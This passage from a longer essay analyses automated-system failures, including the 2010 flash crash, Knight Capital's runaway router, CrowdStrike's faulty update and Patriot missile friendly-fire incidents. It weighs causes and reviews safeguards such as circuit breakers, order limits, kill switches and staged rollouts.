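In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen reverse the usual story and argue that arbitrage between markets broke down first. Once arbitrageurs stopped linking the E-mini to SPY and to individual shares, anyone selling E-minis could reach only the buyers in that one market. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that at the worst moment a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY. In Menkveld and Yueshen's account, the fund company was a victim of the crash because it did most of its selling after the breakdown,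 at an estimated cost of between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. They call their evidence suggestive and leave open why arbitrage failed.

The last suspected cause is a person, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. British authorities arrested him in April 2015. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept four to six very large sell orders on display, always at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade with them.

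Sarao admitted the allegations in a settlement described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). On 6 May the program modified its orders more than 81,000 times and traded only 81 contracts. The orders were worth $170 million to just over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all waiting offers to sell. He cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steep fall began. In 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

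Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, which the regulators had listed as one factor among several, so his guilt does not show that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders as far from the current price as his affect later prices, and found little or no relationship. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the official account consistent with the data. The CFTC's complaint accuses him of using the program on over 400 trading days in five years, and only one of those days had a flash crash, which also suggests that he didn't cause it. Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some firms' programs were monitoring for such distant orders, because nobody outside the firms has seen the code.

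### What the programs were built to do

None of these accounts requires a program with an aim of its own. The fund company's program did one multiplication a minute and could take only one kind of action. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted what it would do at any volume. By the standards of the reassuring view, it was about as simple and tightly scoped as an automated system can be. But its effects were not bounded in the same way, because its orders changed the volume and price that thousands of other traders were responding to.

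The crash resulted mainly from the way different groups' trading programs interacted. The fund company wanted to reduce its risk, high-frequency traders wanted to hold very little, arbitrageurs wanted to close price gaps, and the firms that trade shares wanted to avoid losses while the data looked wrong. Each group's programs served its purpose reasonably well, but together they produced share prices of one cent, which none of their owners had reason to want.

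It is harder to say whether the fund company's program was misaligned. It carried out its instruction exactly, and the instruction left out the sale price, which the company surely cared about. That might count as misalignment under Narayanan and Kapoor's wider definition. But the program didn't steer towards a crash, and if someone had blocked its orders, it would not have tried another way to sell. The company's choice of that program for such a large order, on an afternoon when traders were nervous, looks more like an operator's error. Sarao's case was deliberate misuse, because his program misled other traders just as he intended.

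The crash provides only limited evidence about fast systems. The fund company's rule is the only one that is public, and it was slow. It used a minute's worth of trading and ran for about 20 minutes, so a person could have switched it off. The high-frequency traders' programs had very little time to respond, and their behaviour fits a simple instruction to keep holdings small. But economists inferred that instruction from the programs' trades, and more complicated software could have produced the same pattern.

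This kind of loop doesn't require speed either. In the crash of October 1987, large investors using a strategy called portfolio insurance sold futures as prices fell, and their selling pushed prices down further. That crash took a full day. In 2010 the worst of the fall in the E-mini took four and a half minutes, which left people far less time to work out what was going on.

### Smaller and later crashes

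Much smaller crashes happen often. In a 2013 paper on what they called a new machine ecology, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 in American shares between 2006 and 2011. They included a crash if the price moved by more than 0.8 per cent in under a second and a half, in at least ten consecutive steps in the same direction. They saw these events as signs that crowds of competing programs were acting faster than people could intervene.

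Others doubt that explanation. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute at least 60 per cent of such events mainly to large market orders. A market order is an instruction to trade at once at whatever price is available, so a big one can use up all the nearby offers, and a person could send it by hand. Within 100 trades of each event, fewer than 40 per cent of prices had recovered completely, although a quarter were almost back to normal after a single trade.

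*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes mini flash crashes to market regulation. One of the two types it describes begins with an intermarket sweep order, which American rules allow an exchange to fill without checking for better prices elsewhere. If this explanation is right, a count of mini crashes greatly overstates how often trading programs cause crashes by reacting to one another.

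Larger flash events have also continued. INSEAD Knowledge mentions one in 2013, after hackers reported explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and several in 2019. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reviewed a sudden fall in the pound on 7 October 2016. It saw the episode as one of a series that had spread to markets whose size had once partly protected them.

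The most recent dispute is in India. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of the National Stock Exchange of India, blamed algorithms for turmoil in its closing auction. A closing auction collects orders at the end of the day and fills them at a single price. Chauhan said that traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. "Retrain" might refer to machine learning or simply mean "adjust".

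Like CME Group in 2010, Chauhan was defending the exchange's market against the charge of bad design. When programs and market rules interact badly, changing either may solve the problem, so a dispute over which is to blame can be partly about who should pay for the change. An auction gives traders little reason to race each other by milliseconds, so if algorithms did cause the trouble in India, their speed may not have been the reason.

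### What circuit breakers stop and what they miss

The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 is the best-known success of a circuit breaker. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how the safeguard, called Stop Logic, worked. It takes effect when a chain of waiting orders would push the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, that range was six index points in either direction, or a little over half a per cent. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to set a new starting price. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to read a screen, so programs probably placed many of the orders that ended the fall.

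The pause may not be the only reason prices recovered. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately after. Traders who had withdrawn because the data made no sense may have come back when they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think delayed data was the main cause of the crash.

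The American market also had circuit breakers that could halt all share trading, but prices did not fall far enough on 6 May to trigger them. Regulators soon added a five-minute pause for any of the larger shares whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Since 2013, all share trading has stopped for 15 minutes if, before 3:25 p.m., the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, as it did four times in March 2020. The fall in 2010 would have been large enough to trigger this halt. A halt at about 2:45 would have lasted until about 3:00, by which time most prices had recovered, so it could have prevented many of the absurd trades.

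A price limit doesn't stop moves smaller than the limit. A share that drops by 1 per cent in a tenth of a second counts as a crash by Johnson's measure, but the drop is far too small to trigger a 10 per cent limit. Limits also don't stop programs that lose money steadily without moving prices much, and they don't correct a bad instruction. When the E-mini reopened, the fund company's program started selling again.

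It also matters which markets a pause covers. The pause in the E-mini did not apply to shares, and the worst prices in individual shares came after it. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* finds that the division of trading among many venues helps explain extreme price moves, and warns that another flash crash could still happen despite later reforms.

The trading firms' private pauses were also circuit breakers, and they made the crash worse. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms paused together, almost no buyers were left. An exchange's halt avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers at the same time.

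Even a market-wide halt can backfire if investors expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, and the authorities suspended the rule that week. Investors may have rushed to sell before trading stopped.

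### The flash war argument

Some military analysts fear that automated forces could trigger each other in the same way. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, developed the comparison in *Army of None* (2018). In a flash war, one side's system would respond to a movement or a false alarm, the other side's would respond in turn, and the fighting would spread before either government had decided to fight.

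The loop has the same arithmetic as the volume-following program. If each attack provokes r attacks in reply and r is below 1, the exchange dies out. If r is 1.5, one initial attack leads to about 58 attacks in the tenth round of replies. For that to happen without a human decision, both sides must have given machines permission to attack, and each side's system must treat the other's replies as grounds for a bigger reply.

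Purely defensive weapons mostly fail this test. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles gives the enemy's guns nothing to shoot at, so two such guns can face each other without setting each other off. The Pentagon's exemption from senior review covers only defensive weapons of roughly this kind. The danger grows if a system can also fire at whatever launched the missile, or if it can mistake a patrol aircraft for an attack.

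Physical weapons also slow the loop down. High-frequency traders could pass the same contract back and forth many times in 14 seconds, but a missile can be used only once and takes minutes to arrive. Ten rounds with a ten-minute flight time would take an hour and forty minutes, which would give people some chance to intervene. Ten rounds of cyber conflict might take a tenth of a second. The flash crash is therefore a much closer analogy for cyber weapons, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out, than for missiles.

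Militaries have no shared circuit breaker. The exchange could halt trading in the E-mini because every order passed through its computers and every trader had accepted its rules. No institution has that kind of control over two hostile states. Hotlines and agreements on avoiding incidents at sea help leaders calm a crisis, but they depend on people having time to talk.

A state can still limit its own systems, for example by capping the number of shots they may fire before a person approves more. In one respect, such limits should work better than the trading firms' pauses did in 2010. A firm that paused removed a buyer from a market that badly needed buyers, whereas a military system that pauses gives the other side's system less to respond to. But a pause could be disastrous if the attack is real, so each side has a reason to set its limits high.

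There is no public record of a flash war, and the closest evidence comes from a war game. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the research institute RAND, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because people played the game, it shows how they expected such systems to behave and how they reacted to them. This is weaker evidence than a record of two real systems escalating against each other.

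The lack of a real flash war is only mildly reassuring. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, and a crash on the scale of 2010 is still rare. Opposing military systems that are both free to attack have hardly ever interacted, so there has been little opportunity for a flash war.

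## Fixed rules that failed at speed at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

The flash crash arose from many traders' programs reacting to one another, but one company's software can do serious damage by itself. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades made because one of its servers was running old code. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update to its product. Neither failure involved a learned goal or competition between rival machines.

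### The eighth server

Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10 per cent of all trading in American listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent one or more child orders to exchanges to fill each one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

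SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg. While it ran, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

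In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The router used a yes-or-no flag on each order to determine which code would handle it. For the new code, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, which was safe only if Knight also removed Power Peg from every server. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

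On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares in about 45 minutes, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the companies that it had not meant to buy. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. For 37 of the companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the share price moved by over 10 per cent.

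People had chances to prevent this or cut it short. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

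Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, presumably because it was the most obvious change. Orders with the reused flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

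### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can see new programs start and block hostile ones. An error there can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released descriptions of new attack patterns without these stages, and customers couldn't delay them. It designed these descriptions to respond to changing threats "at operational speed", because they are little use if they arrive after the attack.

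CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these descriptions crashed Windows. In February 2024 the company added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. A description based on the template could specify what to look for in 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

The mismatch had no effect for almost five months. The twenty-first field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, in the first four descriptions that CrowdStrike released and in every test, including the fixed set of 12 automated cases. The sensor therefore never had to look up a value.

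At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more descriptions, one of which specified something to match in the twenty-first field. The company's validation program approved it because the program was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory, treated that as the address of some text, and crashed Windows because the address was invalid.

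A bounds check would have prevented the crash by confirming that the requested position was inside the list before the program read the item there. The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. CrowdStrike added the check within a week. It also added a test that compares the requested position with the length of the list whenever it builds a new version of the sensor.

The company withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that had crashed needed repair by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services, and hospitals, airlines and banks all lost systems. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites an estimate of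 $5.4 billion in costs in the United States alone. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level until 29 July.

CrowdStrike's automation distributed a faulty file and compared data with a pattern. It did not mistake anyone for an attacker or decide to attack anything, whereas some security agents now under development choose their own actions. CrowdStrike says the attack descriptions were separate from the sensor's machine-learning models.

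### Simple reasoning and large effects

Both cases support the view that software can act fast and still be simple. The faulty parts followed fixed rules, and investigators could trace each failure from the original mistake to the damage. CrowdStrike published its full analysis 18 days after the crash and identified the exact instruction that failed, which would be much harder to do with a learned policy.

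But people traced these faults only after the failures. Knight's staff had access to the code throughout the 45 minutes and still removed the wrong part. A fixed rule is readable in principle, but Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years or tested it since disabling its counter.

These two cases can't show that most fast systems are simple. The Falcon sensor also contains machine-learning models, which CrowdStrike released through a careful, staged process. It sent out the simple attack descriptions with fewer precautions, and those caused the crash. A company that assumes simple components are safe may check them less and lose some of the safety that simplicity was supposed to provide.

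The cases also count against the step from simple reasoning to small harm. Knight's loss can be written as a product:

loss = loss per trade × trades per second × seconds until someone stops it

Knight lost about $115 per trade, at about 1,480 trades per second for 45 minutes, for a total of about $460 million. A person making the same mistake by hand might manage one trade every ten seconds and lose about $31,000 in the same time. For CrowdStrike, the number of copies mattered more than the number of actions, because one bad file crashed millions of computers running the same software. Neither the speed nor the number of copies depends on how sophisticated the reasoning is.

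The two kinds of harm also differ in how much stopping the system quickly helps. Knight's loss grew with time, so halting the router after one minute would have saved most of the money. Each CrowdStrike crash happened in an instant, and withdrawing the file could not undo it.

Much of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever traded with it. Some other traders got better prices as a result, and some got worse ones. The damage to the wider economy was therefore smaller than Knight's $460 million loss. The loss still left Knight short of capital, and its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, the following year. CrowdStrike's failure cancelled flights and disrupted hospitals, with no similar gains to offset the harm.

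Both cases were mainly software faults, not misalignment, and at Knight the technician's error and the attempted repair made the failure worse. Nothing in the code of Power Peg or the CrowdStrike sensor favoured losing money or crashing Windows. No training process shaped the components that failed, so they can't show whether a simple system could acquire an unintended aim.

Both failures reveal a weakness in the argument that people keep control through the slow loop. Knight had days to install its code correctly, and CrowdStrike had months to notice that its software supplied 20 inputs where 21 were expected. In both companies, people made the important mistakes in the slow loop, without any time pressure from the machine, and the fast loop then repeated them too quickly for anyone to keep up.

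### Limits on orders and kill switches

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC anticipated a failure much like Knight's. It imagined a faulty algorithm that placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If no one noticed for two minutes, the algorithm would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that safeguards had to work before an order reached the market, and adopted what is now called the market access rule.

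The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates or are outside reasonable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. SEC staff added in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that people may do these checks by hand only for orders they also handle by hand. If any electronic system helps carry out an order, the checks must be automated.

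Not all of these limits would have caught Knight's error. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of individual orders would probably have let them through. Knight did have a price limit, which stopped orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the best available price. But it didn't apply to opening-auction orders that Knight had received before the market opened, including the 212 customer orders.

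Comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders coming in would have worked much better. If a customer orders 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, any further child order is a mistake. The counter that Knight moved in 2005 had made this check.

A limit on the total position would also have worked. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. The final position was about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. At a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in under a second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the position, Knight would then have lost roughly $7 million. The position probably grew unevenly, since the failed repair sent more orders to Power Peg, but an automatic limit would still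 have acted faster than any person could.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year by then, with some requirements delayed until November 2011. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls, but they mostly listed existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not look more broadly for similar risks. The SEC (2013) described its case over the August 2012 failure as its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle it.

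Some firms still have similar gaps. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that lacked reasonable limits on orders or did not make sure temporary limit increases were reversed. Others excluded certain types of order from their controls, much as Knight had done with its price limit. FINRA recommends that firms test whether their automatic blocks work and consider limits on activity over short periods as well as on single orders.

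A kill switch at the exchange could protect the market if a broker's own limits fail. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* reports a proposal, made at an SEC meeting, for exchanges to cut off any broker whose trading volume passed a preset threshold. In September 2013, after trading in Nasdaq-listed shares was interrupted, the SEC (2013) announced that exchanges and other market bodies would propose rules to allow kill switches.

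An exchange's kill switch would probably have reduced Knight's loss, but the right threshold is hard to choose. Knight normally handled a tenth of the market, so a threshold high enough to allow its busiest ordinary days might have let the faulty orders continue for some time. The exchange also couldn't see the customers' original orders, which were the clearest evidence that something was wrong. Market-wide pauses would have helped even less, because Knight's purchases and sales were nearly equal and so were unlikely to move the market as a whole.

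### Staged rollout

CrowdStrike's most important remedy was to release attack descriptions in stages. It now sends each one to a small group of computers first, watches for problems, and then either extends the release to larger groups or withdraws it. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works across thousands of services at Facebook's parent company. Before a change moves to its next stage, an automatic check compares computers that have received it with similar ones that haven't. If crashes or errors have increased among the changed computers, most of Meta's release systems restore the previous version without waiting for a person. The comparison avoids many false alarms because a surge in traffic affects both groups.

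This would have caught CrowdStrike's error quickly, because the sensor crashed Windows the next time it had to evaluate the new pattern. If the first stage had included 1 per cent of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 machines would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. The check would have needed to treat missing data as a warning, though, because a crashed computer can't report an error. Meta's checks can include a rule for this.

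Staged rollout works less well for faults that build up slowly. KL and colleagues explain that some appear only after hours of use, and engineers can't delay a release indefinitely. False alarms are also a problem, because each one holds up a release and engineers start to ignore a check that is often wrong. Over one year, Meta cut its false-alarm rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent.

Delay is especially risky in security, because computers in the later groups remain exposed to a new attack while the first group tests the defence. Companies face the same dilemma with security patches. *To Patch or Not to Patch* mentions a survey in which over half of the professionals thought a badly executed patch was a greater risk to stability than a data breach. For an urgent threat, a first stage of ten minutes might be a reasonable compromise, and would have been long enough to expose a fault as obvious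 as CrowdStrike's.

A staged release can also miss a fault if the faulty code doesn't run during the release. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the orders that triggered Power Peg arrived only on 1 August. CrowdStrike had also released the sensor version with the mismatch in stages, months before any description used the twenty-first field.

Google Cloud had the same problem in 2025. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) explains that faulty code in the service that checks customers' requests caused no trouble during its region-by-region release, because it would run only after a later policy change. On 12 June that change spread through a database that copies its contents around the world. The resulting outage lasted seven hours and affected more than 70 services, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). The failed programs all restarted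 together and overloaded regional databases, so recovery added to the damage, as it had at Knight.

Companies therefore need to release new data and settings in stages, as well as new code. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes another case, in which a faulty update to the internet company Cloudflare's bot management system made services unavailable worldwide. For Knight, however, even a gradual start to the new orders might not have been enough, because seven of its eight servers would have handled them correctly. Knight needed to test one flagged order on every server before connecting any of them to the market.

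## Air defence crews and computers that shot down friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American units using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets in 11 days, killing three people. Unlike the software at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, which acted without anyone approving each step, an air defence system has a crew who can approve or stop a launch, which ought to catch some of the computer's mistakes. In one of the Patriot cases the crew decided to fire, and in the other an officer gave an order without realising that it would launch a missile.

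### How Patriot identifies a target

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army first fielded in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to stop ballistic missiles. Its radar builds a track for each object, which is a record of where the object has been and how it is moving. Software compares the track with stored profiles and shows the crew a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so a crew that sees one approaching has good reason to think its own radar is the target.

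*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists some of the evidence that Patriot's software uses, including an object's flight path, where it came from and whether it follows the rules for friendly air traffic. Patriot also sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. Missiles don't answer, and neither do friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

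Each profile has to cover a range of speeds and angles. Patriot will miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected if the range is too narrow, and some friendly aircraft will fall inside the range if it is too wide. Patriot seems to have followed fixed rules, because the British inquiry describes the criteria as programmed into the computer. Bode and Watts cite that inquiry but write that the targeting algorithm was trained on a data set, which would make it a learned policy.

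Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare Patriot's operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, but a person "in the loop" has to order each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its preset criteria unless a person "on the loop" halts it. If the crew does nothing because it is distracted or unsure, Patriot holds its fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

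### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the jet began its descent, its flight path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol for one coming directly towards them. The jet did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing both people on board.

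A person probably decided to launch the missile. The inquiry does not name the battery's operating mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide, which fits semi-automatic mode. It also says the battery was working "autonomously", meaning without a direct link to battalion headquarters. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, states that each engagement needed human approval and that the operator accepted the system's wrong identification. Kahn and colleagues also report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the target.

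The inquiry found that the crew had a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time from the first warning and the time left once the crew understood it. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had statements from British and American witnesses.

A minute is a very long time for a computer, and the inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Part of the time pressure came from that training, since no missile was about to hit them.

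Much of the error came from missing data. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

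The machine's rules were also at fault. Its missile profile was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. One of the criteria for classifying something as a hostile missile was the absence of an IFF reply. The Tornado's failure to reply may therefore have seemed to the crew to confirm the symbol on the screen, when it was largely the same evidence the machine had already used to choose that symbol.

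That leaves relatively little blame for the crew. They followed their rules of engagement, which the British inquiry criticised as not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation also found that they had followed existing procedures, and traced the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry listed many more causes, including that planners had routed the jet without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.

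*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies a method for finding where a controller's understanding of a situation differs from the actual situation. The Tornado's crew believed their IFF was working, and the Patriot crew believed the Tornado was a missile. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but an aircrew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

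### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units therefore left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then choose a target but not fire.

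On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and their software already had a target, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

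The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears the target's expected position. There was no ballistic missile there, but the seeker locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

An Army board judged that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair and doubted that the launch crew even knew they had hit an aircraft. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. That was a human error, but the way units were using the system made it easy to make.

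The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It prevents automatic launches, as the standby setting did, but without that setting's hidden danger.

| Setting | If the crew does nothing | What changes that |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Approving the engagement |
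| Automatic, launchers ready | Launch | Halting the engagement |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | No launch | Bringing launchers to ready, which fires at any target already chosen |
| Automatic, Weapon Safe on | No launch | Consenting to the engagement |

In the F/A-18 case, most of the original error was in the data, because interference produced a false target. The software had no step for checking whether the track was plausible, and the tactical director's order removed the last barrier. The seeker then did what it was designed to do, which was to find an object close to the expected position and hit it. The result looks a little like misalignment because the interceptor steered accurately towards something its makers never wanted it to hit, but the mistake had happened before the seeker switched on, and the seeker had not developed an aim of its own.

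### Rules from another war

Hawley traces both shootdowns to the 1970s. A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was little else in the sky, and almost any risk of error was acceptable. Once it had permission to start, the computer did nearly everything.

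Patriot works much lower, in airspace it may share with friendly jets, drones and several kinds of missile. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" there, because they sort objects into fixed categories and can't handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. Automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking over completely.

When the Army first deployed Patriot, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to do very well against Iraqi Scud missiles. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

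Patriot's success against Scuds may not have been real. Bode and Watts note that, according to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the share at less than 9 per cent. Part of the gap came from counting a Scud as intercepted if a Patriot missile exploded close enough to it, even if the Scud survived. If the lower figure is right, the Army's confidence in automatic mode was based partly on an inflated success rate.

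Because of this confidence, the Army also cut the crews' training and put less experienced people at the controls. The person who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to a later account by Scharre that Bode and Watts quote. Hawley reported in 2007 that Patriot's culture encouraged "trusting the system without question", and that tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks. Operator training did not include information about those errors.

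Psychologists call this kind of over-trust automation bias. People watching a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it and may follow it even when other evidence contradicts it. The Army general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the crews' working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

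Automation bias explains how the Army used Patriot better than it explains the decision to fire at the Tornado. A more sceptical crew would have had the same symbol, the same missing reply and no clear view of the surrounding airspace. They might have waited, and that could have been enough to prevent the shootdown. But scepticism is much more useful when people can independently check the machine's output.

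*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought its software. It argues that Patriot malfunctioned because the soldiers who used the system were disconnected from the contractors who wrote its code, and that a better organisational culture within the Army would not have prevented this. The over-broad missile profile supports this argument, since users who knew what weapons Iraq had could have asked for a narrower one. But in 1992 Hawley had warned the people who developed Patriot and its training about automatic mode, and they took no notice. A more receptive Army could at least have trained its crews to expect misclassified tracks.

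### A low error rate among thousands of friendly aircraft

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that there were many chances for such mistakes, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while some 60 Patriot units were watching the sky.

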